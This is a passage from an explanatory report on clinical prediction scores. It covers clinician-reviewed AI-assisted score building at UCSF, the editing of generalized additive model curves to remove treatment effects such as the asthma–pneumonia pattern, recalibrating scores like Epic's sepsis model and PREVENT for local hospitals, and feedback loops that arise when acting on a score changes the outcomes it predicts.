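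The team then checked each campus separately and found an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three quarters of the children, and as a trauma referral centre it sees more severe cases. Loss of consciousness separated injured from uninjured children well there but poorly at Mission Bay. In the fourth round, the team gave both campuses equal weight when fitting. The AUC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay, with 0.91 overall. An earlier preprint by Feng and colleagues gives 0.80 for Mission Bay, which is still a clear improvement.

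The weight for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 in the third round to 1.58 in the fourth, which means it multiplies the odds by about 5 instead of about 77. The other concepts in the final score are altered mental status, headache, head trauma and a normal gait, which lowers the risk. Head trauma has a weight of only 0.08 and applies to 95% of the children, so it barely affects the ranking.

### The kidney-injury score

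An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists built the kidney score from notes that anaesthetists had written before surgery. The notes covered 800 patients who developed kidney injury and 800 who did not. The team limited the score to ten concepts, close to the 11 features in the existing Kheterpal model. After the last round, they also tested every version on patients from a later period.

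| Version | AUC, January 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: patient characteristics only | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Round 2: surgical factors added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3: sharper definitions | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list of 30 risk factors | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal model | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

The first round did badly because the instructions mentioned only patient characteristics. The team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Once the agent could consider operation type, it found that minimally invasive surgery lowered the risk and exploratory abdominal surgery raised it. The improvement also held for the later patients, so it is the best supported in the study.

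In the third round, the team replaced vague wording that two clinicians might interpret differently. For example, "high-risk surgery" became major surgery, "e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500 mL". The AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.73 on the original patients but fell from 0.77 to 0.76 on the later ones. Clearer questions may make the score more consistent between doctors, but these figures don't show that they make it more accurate. The anaesthetist also suspected that patients' regular medicines would help, but the final score has no separate question about them.

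### How much the clinicians' reviews added

The study gives only weak evidence for asking experts to list risk factors once. Feng and colleagues imitated this common practice by having OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, produce a list for each score. For head injuries, a model built from the list had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the agent's unreviewed first round. In the preprint, a longer list that included features once considered for PECARN reached 0.88, only 0.03 below the final score's AUC. Because the lists came from software, they are an imperfect stand-in for a specialist's. In this study, the doctors contributed more by finding faults in a working score and by naming one missing category, the type of surgery.

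PECARN did much worse, with an AUC of 0.75, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Its designers wanted to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important brain injury, whereas HACHI's label was a diagnosis code from a list of brain injuries. A language model also had to extract PECARN's items from notes, which may omit findings that a doctor would check at the bedside. At thresholds that caught roughly nine in ten injured children, HACHI's score correctly cleared 81% of the uninjured ones and PECARN cleared 56%. However, PECARN caught slightly more of the injured children, and the preprint's 95% confidence intervals for the shares cleared overlap (55% to 88% for HACHI and 0% to 61% for PECARN).

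Neither score is ready to be used to estimate a patient's percentage risk. Half of the patients in the kidney data had kidney injury, compared with 2% to 25% of surgical patients in practice. In a hospital where one patient in ten is affected, a patient the model puts at 50% would have a risk of about 10%. This difference in rates does not change the AUC, but someone would have to correct the baseline before the score was used.

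The team also changed several things at once in response to the reviews, so the effect of each change is unknown. Before the second kidney round, for example, they added surgical factors, asked for more specific concepts and supplied examples from the anaesthetist. The team could also see performance on held-out patients after every round and adjust the procedure in response, which may have inflated the later AUCs. The test on kidney patients from 2024 doesn't have this problem, because the team assembled it only after the last round.

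The data were all historical, and both the data and the team came from one institution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not have found the same concepts or reached the same accuracy. They found that giving the agent more search steps within a round brought no significant improvement, which suggests that extra computing alone would not have produced the gains. A fairer test would run the agent for several rounds without clinicians and compare the result with scores from two or more independent teams.

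Each round of review took one to two hours. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) gives a total of less than eight hours for work that often takes months, and reports that the researchers plan to test the scores in clinical settings.

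## Can a finished model be edited to match clinical knowledge?

The UCSF team had to refit its scores after every review, but clinicians can edit a finished generalized additive model (GAM) directly, for example by flattening part of a curve on a screen. A GAM has one curve per feature and adds up one value from each curve.

### One curve per feature

A GAM has this form:

g(y) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fk(xk)

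In this equation, y is the predicted risk, x1 to xk are the patient's features, and b0 is the baseline. Each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a contribution. The function g sets the scale, which is log-odds for a yes/no outcome such as death, so the right-hand side is a sum of log-odds, as in the invented sepsis score. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Unlike a straight line, a curve can show that very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous.

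Most of the GAMs in this section are explainable boosting machines, which learn their curves from boosted trees. *Explainable Boosting Machine*, from the documentation of the free software library InterpretML, describes the method as ordinary boosting in which each tree can use only one feature. The algorithm fits a small tree to age, adds a small fraction of it to the model, does the same for temperature and every other feature, and then starts again with age. The steps are small so that the order of the features does not matter. With large steps, the first of two correlated features would get the credit for both. Adding up all the age trees at the end gives a stepped curve for age. Since 2024, the library's default has mixed this fixed rotation with steps on whichever feature improves the model most, which can change the curves.

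A finished curve works as a lookup table. For an 87-year-old, the software reads one number from the age curve and adds it to the baseline and the numbers from the other curves. The age curve doesn't depend on any other feature, so a doctor can change it without changing the other contributions. Epic's sepsis model has no such curve to edit, because one of its trees may combine age with lactate and pulse.

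### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known argument for editing comes from an American project of the mid-1990s, described by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC on one dataset of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

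Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. Yet the project's doctors thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably real, as Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The recorded outcomes therefore reflected the care as well as the illness, which is called a treatment effect. A hospital that used the model to choose outpatients might have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because they were admitted.

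Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home and 7% would die with intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If every patient with asthma in the records had intensive care, the model learns 7% for that group. That figure is right for an insurer predicting how many of its customers will die under the usual care, and Caruana accepts that the unedited model would suit insurers better. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient with asthma needs the 20% figure, which the records don't contain.

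The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, such as removing the feature or retraining without asthma patients. But they decided not to use the network on patients because they could not see what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The team instead chose logistic regression, where anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

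In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. The GAM had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before editing either curve. The findings support the original team's caution, since the neural network had probably learned the same patterns.

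### Deleting a curve and leaving out a feature

The simplest repair is to delete the asthma curve. The software shifts every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero and puts the overall level of risk into the baseline, so deleting a curve does not raise or lower predictions overall. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, the baseline is −2.1, and the asthma curve adds −0.54 for patients with asthma and +0.06 for everyone else. The table shows the risk for patients whose other features add up to zero.

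| Version of the invented model | Risk with asthma | Risk without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| original | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| asthma curve deleted | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| value for asthma redrawn at +0.4 | 15.4% | 11.5% |

Deleting the asthma curve treats asthma as irrelevant, which is safer than treating it as protective but probably still wrong. Redrawing the curve can make the predicted risk higher than average, but a doctor then has to decide how much higher, because the data do not contain that number.

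Unlike editing the finished model, retraining it without the asthma feature would spread the error to other features. The pneumonia data also record wheezing, which is common in people with asthma. Without the asthma feature, wheezing patients would die less often than their other features suggest, so the algorithm would lower the contribution of wheezing to the risk score. Patients with asthma would keep part of their misleadingly low risk, and patients who wheeze for other reasons would now share it. The error would also be harder to spot, because several curves would each look only slightly odd.

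For this reason, Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, advises developers to train on every feature, including the suspect ones, and to delete or edit curves afterwards. Most of the treatment effect then appears in the asthma curve, where people can see it. The same reasoning applies to rules that risk must never fall as a feature increases. SHAPoint can impose such rules during training, but InterpretML's documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* generally recommends imposing them afterwards, because during training a correlated feature can make up for the restriction and hide the pattern that the rule was meant to remove.

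*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows when developers should exclude a feature from a model whose label is only a stand-in for the true outcome. They should leave it out if, given the other features, its correlations with the stand-in and with the true outcome have opposite signs. Asthma fits this description because it is associated with fewer recorded deaths but a higher risk of dying without treatment. By this rule, a model without asthma is better than one that includes it unedited. Developers could also train with the feature and then edit its curve, but only in a model that people can read. For a neural network, leaving the feature out may be the best choice available.

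### Redrawing curves with GAM Changer

The original way to edit a GAM was to write code. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer that lets doctors do it in a web browser. The user selects a stretch of a curve and chooses an operation:

- Interpolating replaces the stretch with a straight line between its two ends.
- Aligning flattens it to the level of its left end, its right end or its average.
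- Forcing it to be monotone makes the smallest changes after which the curve only rises, or only falls.
- Deleting sets the contribution to zero.

The monotone operation averages neighbouring bands that are in the wrong order. Suppose four bands of a curve that should rise contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with 300 patients in the second band and 100 in the third. The two middle bands become 0.45, their average weighted by the number of patients, and the other two do not change.

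A doctor on the team had trained a model on data from 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, and used the tool to edit it. The predicted risk was high for low and high temperatures, as doctors would expect, but it dipped between 103 and 104°F (39.4 to 40°C). The team suspected a treatment effect. Doctors may first give such a child a drug to lower the fever and wait to see if it works, so any sepsis treatment starts too late to be counted. The doctor flattened the dip because it could make these children look healthier than they were. The doctor also made the curve rise from 104 to 105.5°F and replaced a peak near 96°F (35.6°C), which had no physiological explanation, with a straight line.

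The choice of editing operation also matters. For breathing rate, the risk wavered between 7 and 40 breaths a minute above normal for the child's age. The doctor removed the wavering by forcing the curve to be monotone, which kept a level stretch between 8 and 28. Many children in that range have asthma or bronchiolitis, a common chest infection, and are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. A straight line would have removed the level stretch along with the wavering.

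When editing the blood pressure scores, the doctor preferred a false alarm to a missed case of sepsis. The predicted risk fell again at very low readings, which are rare and often measurement errors, and the doctor raised it to the level of the less extreme readings. A sudden rise at very high readings was probably also due to errors, but the doctor left it alone. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm. Even for sepsis, false alarms take up staff time, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many more the edits would cause.

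The team also edited the pneumonia model. Its predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100, to the level of patients about 30 years younger. The drop could be chance, since the data contained few people of that age, or people who live that long could be unusually robust. Doctors feared that using the model would deprive very old patients of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28, and two of them who had survived were now wrongly predicted to die. This lowered accuracy, the share of correct yes/no predictions, by 0.0004.

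The risk also jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The team replaced the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line so that patients just below the jump would not miss care. It also deleted the effect of asthma, and noted that some people would argue for setting that risk higher than average.

### Accuracy is a poor judge of an edit

The loss of two correct predictions is little evidence of whether the edit was right. The 5,000 patients were a sample of those whose records had trained the model, so their outcomes reflected the same treatment effects. In the invented example, 7% of the patients with asthma die in any sample from the same hospitals, because they all receive intensive care. Raising their predicted risk to 15% makes the model look worse on such data, even though 15% is closer to the 20% that matters for admission. Caruana makes this point in the 2022 slides, explaining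 that a model can score well on test data by learning the wrong pattern. A hospital could measure the true risk by treating some patients with asthma at home, but this would usually be unethical.

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) analysed pneumonia data from 1989 and found that a sudden jump in a risk curve, or a reversal where medicine would expect a steady rise, tends to indicate a treatment effect. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, shows both. Without treatment, risk should rise smoothly with the level in the blood, so a jump suggests that doctors treat patients differently above and below some value.

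These signs don't prove that a pattern is false. Caruana and colleagues had already considered the jump in risk at 86 that Wang's team later smoothed. They thought it might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or be an artefact of the model, and they suggested training on other samples to see if it persisted. If it did, the higher risk would be real under the care those patients received, and the smoothed curve would overstate the risk for people in their early eighties. Wang and colleagues accept that only causal studies could establish how age affects the risk. Without such studies, their edits rest on a judgement about which mistake would be worse.

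When Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, one thought it more "objective" to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns than to edit it by hand. But deciding when the curves look right is also a judgement, and correlated features may hide the unwanted pattern during retraining. Another participant, who works in healthcare, had been removing features whose curves made no sense to experts, a practice Caruana advises against. A third, in finance, reported that smoothing small bumps and forcing curves to be monotone had made models more accurate in use.

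The participants also disagreed about particular edits. In a model that predicted loan repayment, applicants with almost no debt scored slightly worse than those with a little. Five of the seven participants thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because such applicants have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five removed it anyway, one because lenders expect a one-way relationship and the other because they thought people should not be penalised for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to ask financial experts first.

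Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*, built a GAM from 15,589 stays in intensive care in Münster, Germany. It predicted whether a patient would return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting its 85 components. They found problems with 33 and removed 18, most often because they could not work out what the component meant. Other components contradicted medical knowledge or reflected quirks in the records.

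The review found five curves for a blood-clotting test that the hospital had measured differently since 2019, so the patterns learned from older patients no longer applied. That finding alone made the review worthwhile, but the other decisions were less clear. Most curves had some fault, and the reviewers removed only those with an obvious problem that affected many patients. They noticed that they were inventing explanations for curves without evidence and trusting the model more when they understood a curve less. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that a second team would often have chosen differently.

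They also report that the inspection improved performance, raising the AUC from 0.646 to 0.680. However, the model had scored 0.681 before they added five components for pairs of features, all of which the reviewers then removed. The gain therefore came from dropping those five, and removing the other 13 made almost no difference to the AUC. On a second measure, which depends more on how many flagged patients really return, the final model scored 0.119 and the version without pairs 0.130. The differences are within the margin of error, so the study shows that doctors can remove curves with little loss in performance, but gives little evidence that doing so improves predictions.

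An edit can also affect one group of patients more than another. Women live longer than men, so most of the patients affected by the change for people over 100 were women. GAM Changer shows such imbalances by comparing patients in the selected range with all the others. It can also calculate accuracy for one group separately, which is useful because an edit that changes the predictions for 28 people barely changes accuracy averaged over 5,000. The tool records each edit with the reason for it, so a later reviewer can question it, and lets users undo it. Wang and colleagues concede that users could still introduce a harmful bias, and they call for guidelines on editing.

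### Pairs of features and models without curves

Editing a single feature's curve may not be enough when a GAM also includes pairs of features, as many do to improve accuracy. A pair component allows, for example, the effect of age to differ between patients with and without cancer. If a doctor forces the age curve to rise, the pair component stays the same, and the combined risk may still fall with age for some patients. InterpretML's documentation warns that its function for making curves monotone changes only the single curve, and advises leaving out any pair that includes the feature if the risk must rise for everyone.

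*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a way around this. Its models, called CALMs, replace each pair component with several curves for one feature, each for a different group. In a model of bicycle rentals, the time of day has one curve for working days and another for days off, while the usual method needs one curve and seven surfaces. On 24 datasets, CALMs never predicted worse than a plain GAM, and they matched or beat a boosted model with pairs on more than half. In a test with 25 people, participants answered questions more accurately from CALM plots than from the heat maps that display pairs. A doctor could in principle edit the curve for patients with cancer without changing the curve for other patients.

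Neural networks have no curves to redraw. Researchers have changed how some of them behave by altering individual neurons, for example to control the style of a translation. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods can change only a small part of a model's behaviour and may have unknown side effects. A hospital that found the asthma pattern in a network like Sepsis Watch would probably have to change the data or the label and retrain the network.

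None of these studies tested an edited model on patients in care. Hegselmann and colleagues measured only predictions on past records. Wang and colleagues planned to bring the edited sepsis model into a large hospital and follow its performance over time. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not be enough in such a study, because doctors who act on the score change the outcomes. If the higher risk score at 103°F led doctors to treat more children early and fewer became seriously ill, the edited model would seem to overestimate the risk. A trial that compared children's health with and without the edited score would avoid this problem.

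## How is a score corrected for a particular hospital or population?

Editing a curve changes how much one feature counts. But when a hospital adopts a score built elsewhere, the predicted risks are often all too high or too low for its patients. Recalibration can usually fix this by changing the score's baseline or scale while keeping the relative weights of the features. Some differences between hospitals require new weights or new features, which take far more local data to estimate.

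### Why a score fits one hospital and not another

The outcome may be more common in one place than in another. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 2.2% at MetroHealth in Cleveland to 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University. A score's features account for part of such a gap, for instance if one hospital's patients are older. The rest of the gap makes every prediction too high or too low.

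Hospitals also differ in how hard it is to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Changing the baseline cannot fix this, because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk.

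Differences in how hospitals run tests also matter. Epic advises hospitals to discard the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria during that period, compared with 10% at Emory. These patients had no usable score before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each hospital draws and runs the test.

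Care also changes. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptation of Clinical Prediction Models for Application in Local Settings*, wanted their hospital in Utrecht to use a score for nausea and vomiting after surgery. Researchers in Amsterdam had built it from operations in 1997 to 1999, when anaesthetists commonly added nitrous oxide, which makes patients sick, to inhaled anaesthetics. Dutch anaesthetists have since largely stopped using nitrous oxide, so the old weight for inhaled anaesthetics was too high. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

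### Shifting the baseline

The smallest correction adds one number to every patient's log-odds. Statisticians call the baseline of a log-odds formula its intercept, so this is an intercept shift:

new log-odds = old log-odds + shift

shift = log-odds of the observed rate − log-odds of the average predicted risk

Suppose the invented sepsis score predicts an average risk of 12% at a new hospital, but only 6% of patients develop sepsis. The log-odds of 6% are −2.75 and those of 12% are −1.99, so the correction lowers the baseline by 0.76, from −3.0 to −3.76. The predicted risks for the five patients in the earlier table change as follows.

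| Patient | Old log-odds | Old risk | New log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 57% | −0.46 | 39% |
| B | −0.6 | 35% | −1.36 | 20% |
| C | −1.8 | 14% | −2.56 | 7% |
| D | −2.1 | 11% | −2.86 | 5% |
| E | −3.0 | 5% | −3.76 | 2% |

Adding the same number for every patient does not change their ranking, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the alerts do change. With a threshold of 25%, B would have triggered an alert before the shift but not after it.

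This formula corrects slightly too little. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds-ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Tavakoli and Safari, 2021) shows why: the formula calculates the shift from averages, but applying that shift to each patient changes the average risk by less than the formula assumes. Suppose that out of every 100 patients at the new hospital, 69 resemble E, 16 resemble C, 10 resemble B and 5 resemble A. A shift of −0.76 lowers their average predicted risk from 12% to 6.7%, not the intended 6%. Reaching 6% takes a shift of about −0.89, which puts patient B's risk at 18%.

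A hospital with individual patient records can find the exact shift by fitting a logistic regression that holds each patient's old log-odds fixed and estimates only the constant. Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried both methods on ACCEPT, a score that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease, in 571 patients with no history of flare-ups, whose risk it had overestimated. The exact method multiplied everyone's odds by 0.358 and the simple formula by 0.403, so a patient at 50% would drop to 26% or 29%, respectively. The two methods differ more when a score is better at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, because its predictions are then more spread out.

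### Correcting the scale

Sometimes a score is too extreme, with its high risks too high and its low risks too low. No single shift can fix both, so the next step up estimates two numbers:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the new intercept and b is the slope. A slope of 1 means the spread of the predictions was right, and a slope below 1 means it was too wide. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a risk of 5% becomes 19% and a risk of 80% becomes 67%. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes the usual way to estimate a and b, which is to fit a logistic regression on local patients with the old log-odds as its only feature.

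This correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as b is positive. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* recalibrated an American score for heart attacks and strokes to a Chinese population in two ways. One method left the slope at 0.63 for women and 0.66 for men, and the other brought it to 0.94 and 1.01. The C-index, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.730 for women and 0.677 for men with either method. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from more than one percentage point to less than half a point.

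A score may need only a change of scale. *Effect of model updating strategies on the performance of prevalent diabetes risk prediction models* tested five foreign diabetes scores in South Africa, compared ways of updating them, and found that all five gave their features too much weight. After rescaling, the Cambridge and Kuwaiti scores needed no changes to individual features. Different places can also share part of a correction. *ACCEPT 3.0*, a recalibration of the lung-disease score for worldwide use, has a different intercept for each country but the same slope for all of them.

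### New weights and new features

Kappen and colleagues went further with the nausea score because they knew what had changed. They widened its category of high-risk surgery to cover all abdominal operations, and fitted this formula to 1,847 of their own patients:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + c × (inhaled anaesthetic) + d × (outpatient surgery)

The slope b was 0.79, which shrank every old weight by about a fifth. The extra term c was −0.22, so the weight for inhaled anaesthetics went from 0.72 to 0.79 × 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.35. The Amsterdam researchers had studied only inpatients, so the update added a weight for outpatient surgery of −1.16, which cuts the odds of nausea to about a third.

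They then tested the updated score on 3,822 later patients. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, which recalibration alone could not have achieved, and the slope went from 0.57 to 1.00. A model built from scratch on the same 1,847 patients had the same AUC but a slope of 0.89, so keeping the old information helped a little. The updated score still underestimated the later patients' odds of nausea by a factor of about 1.4. Nausea had risen from 35% of patients to 47%. Kappen and colleagues attributed the rise to fewer outpatients, but the updated score already allowed for outpatients, so something else had probably changed too. Outcomes were also missing for a quarter of the later patients.

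Local knowledge also helped with missing data. When nobody had yet recorded whether an operation was high-risk, the software estimated it from the surgeon's specialty. If that was missing too, it used the operating room, since most specialties at the hospital use only one or two rooms.

### How much local data each correction needs

Estimating even a single shift takes a fair number of cases. The shift's standard error is roughly 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of patients and p is the observed rate. With 200 patients and 12 cases of sepsis, the standard error is about 0.3, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from −1.3 to −0.2, and Patient B's corrected risk anywhere from 13% to 31%. With 2,000 patients and 120 cases, the range for Patient B's risk narrows to between 18% and 24%.

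Re-estimating every weight from too few patients can leave a score worse than it was. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, replayed six years of American lung transplants, updating a model of one-year survival every quarter. Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths. Pooled over all quarters, the results were:

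| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | AUC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| shift the intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| refit intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| refit the whole model | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

The refitted model's predictions were so extreme that they were almost useless as probabilities. When the researchers refitted it each quarter on the previous two years of patients (about 3,650 people and 480 deaths), the AUC recovered to 0.602 and the calibration slope to 0.76. This was still no better than recalibration, which changes only one or two numbers. Recalibration was better than leaving the model alone, mainly because the death rate had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, which made the old baseline too high.

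Some developers use a statistical test to choose the correction. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* describes the closed testing procedure, which compares no update, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, and entirely new weights. It accepts new weights only with enough evidence that they differ from the old ones. Even with this requirement, in the lung-transplant data the procedure selected a full refit in five quarters and ended with an AUC of 0.575 and a slope of 0.12. It did well only with more patients.

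*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) offers a quick way to calculate how many patients a planned update needs. This shortcut works best with plenty of patients and outcomes, according to *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*. A small hospital would do better with the slower simulations that the framework also provides. Most methodologists prefer updating a model to building a new one. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, finds wide agreement that a new model wastes the findings of earlier studies.

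### Epic's sepsis model before and after local training

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used the same weights in every hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged were in patients who had not received timely antibiotics, for whom an alert could help most.

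Epic and the researchers had used different labels for sepsis. One of the researchers told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The choice of label does not fully explain the differences in results, however. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

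For the second version, Epic chooses the inputs and form of the model, and each hospital matches those inputs to its own records and trains the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

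It is unclear how much of this gain came from local training. The new version also replaced a regression with boosted trees and addressed faults in the old design, which had used antibiotic orders as a feature, and Wong and colleagues had no copy without local training to compare it with. The locally trained model's performance also varied by site, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.85 at the two specialist centres and 0.90 and 0.92 at the systems that included community or safety-net hospitals. Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

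A locally trained model can also perform unevenly within a hospital group, much as the head-injury score did on its two campuses. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues measured how well the model predicted sepsis in the next eight hours and found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that checks only the overall AUC would miss that the model performs worst for its sickest patients.

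### Tailoring a heart-risk score in Boston

PREVENT, a set of equations the American Heart Association released in 2023, estimates a person's risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. It underestimated risk at three large American health systems, including Mass General Brigham, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025). Aniket Zinzuwadia, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told the hospital that local populations can differ in their make-up, risk factors and how their doctors practise.

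Zinzuwadia, Demler and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Risk Prediction Models to Local Populations*, kept PREVENT intact and trained a second model to adjust its results, using the records of 95,326 New England patients with no earlier heart attack or stroke. This boosted-tree model takes very few inputs, chiefly age, sex and the PREVENT risk, and produces an adjusted ten-year risk. It can correct the PREVENT risk differently for, say, older women and younger men, which a single intercept and slope cannot do. The researchers also constrained the trees to preserve the known direction of each risk factor's effect.

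In 38,137 patients held out of training, PREVENT's predicted risks differed significantly from the observed ones, while the adjusted version's did not. The adjusted version was also better calibrated than a conventionally recalibrated one, though the C-index changed by only about 0.01. The adjustment moved 11.5% of patients across the 7.5% risk threshold, which might have changed their conversations about treatment. The better calibration suggests that more of these changes were right than wrong, but the study used past records and did not test whether they would have improved patients' health.

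Other hospitals may not see the same gain. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the PREVENT equations at Duke University's health system. They found that the equations underestimated risk only modestly and that local adaptation barely improved calibration. A hospital therefore has reason to check a score on its own patients before changing it.

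### When a score changes the outcomes it predicts

All these corrections rely on local outcomes, which clinicians change when they act on a score, as they would with the edited model for childhood sepsis. If 12 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 35% develop sepsis, the score may overstate their risk, or doctors may have acted on the alerts and prevented the other 23 expected cases.

Suppose the second explanation is right, the hospital recalibrates the score each year on the previous year's outcomes, and doctors treat every patient who scores above 20%.

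| Year | Predicted risk for patients like B | Alert? | Share who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | yes | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | no | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | yes | 12% |

In the second year, the score rates these patients as safe because its use protected them in the first, and 23 more of every 100 develop sepsis. The pneumonia model was wrong about asthma for a similar reason, but ordinary care had protected those patients.

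Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove in general that updating a score can bias it when clinicians have acted on its earlier predictions. A higher predicted risk brings more treatment, which lowers the observed risk and so the next prediction. If a one-point rise in the prediction lowers the observed risk by one point or more, the successive scores end up alternating between two values. If the reduction is smaller, they can converge. For example, if the observed risk is 35% minus half the predicted risk, the yearly predictions run 35%, 17.5%, 26% and 22%, and settle at about 23%. This is patients' risk with the treatment that a score of 23% prompts, not their risk without it.

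The proof assumes that the hospital trains each new score only on the latest period and that nothing else changes. Real hospitals pool several years of data, and their doctors follow some alerts and ignore others, so the swings would usually be smaller. The individual weights can still be wrong. Liley and colleagues describe a score that identifies a drug as a cause of emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, admissions fall, and the next version underestimates the drug's danger.

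Acting on a score can also make a wrong prediction come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. A model gives patients with failing lungs after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get the machine, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model gives such patients a 0% chance, even if the machine has improved enough to save some of them.

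Sepsis scores may have a milder version of this problem. An alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that the sepsis label requires, so it can look right even when the patient was not infected. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new Epic model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. But the new model replaced an older one that was already sending alerts, so the comparison does not show how either model affected care compared with no alerts.

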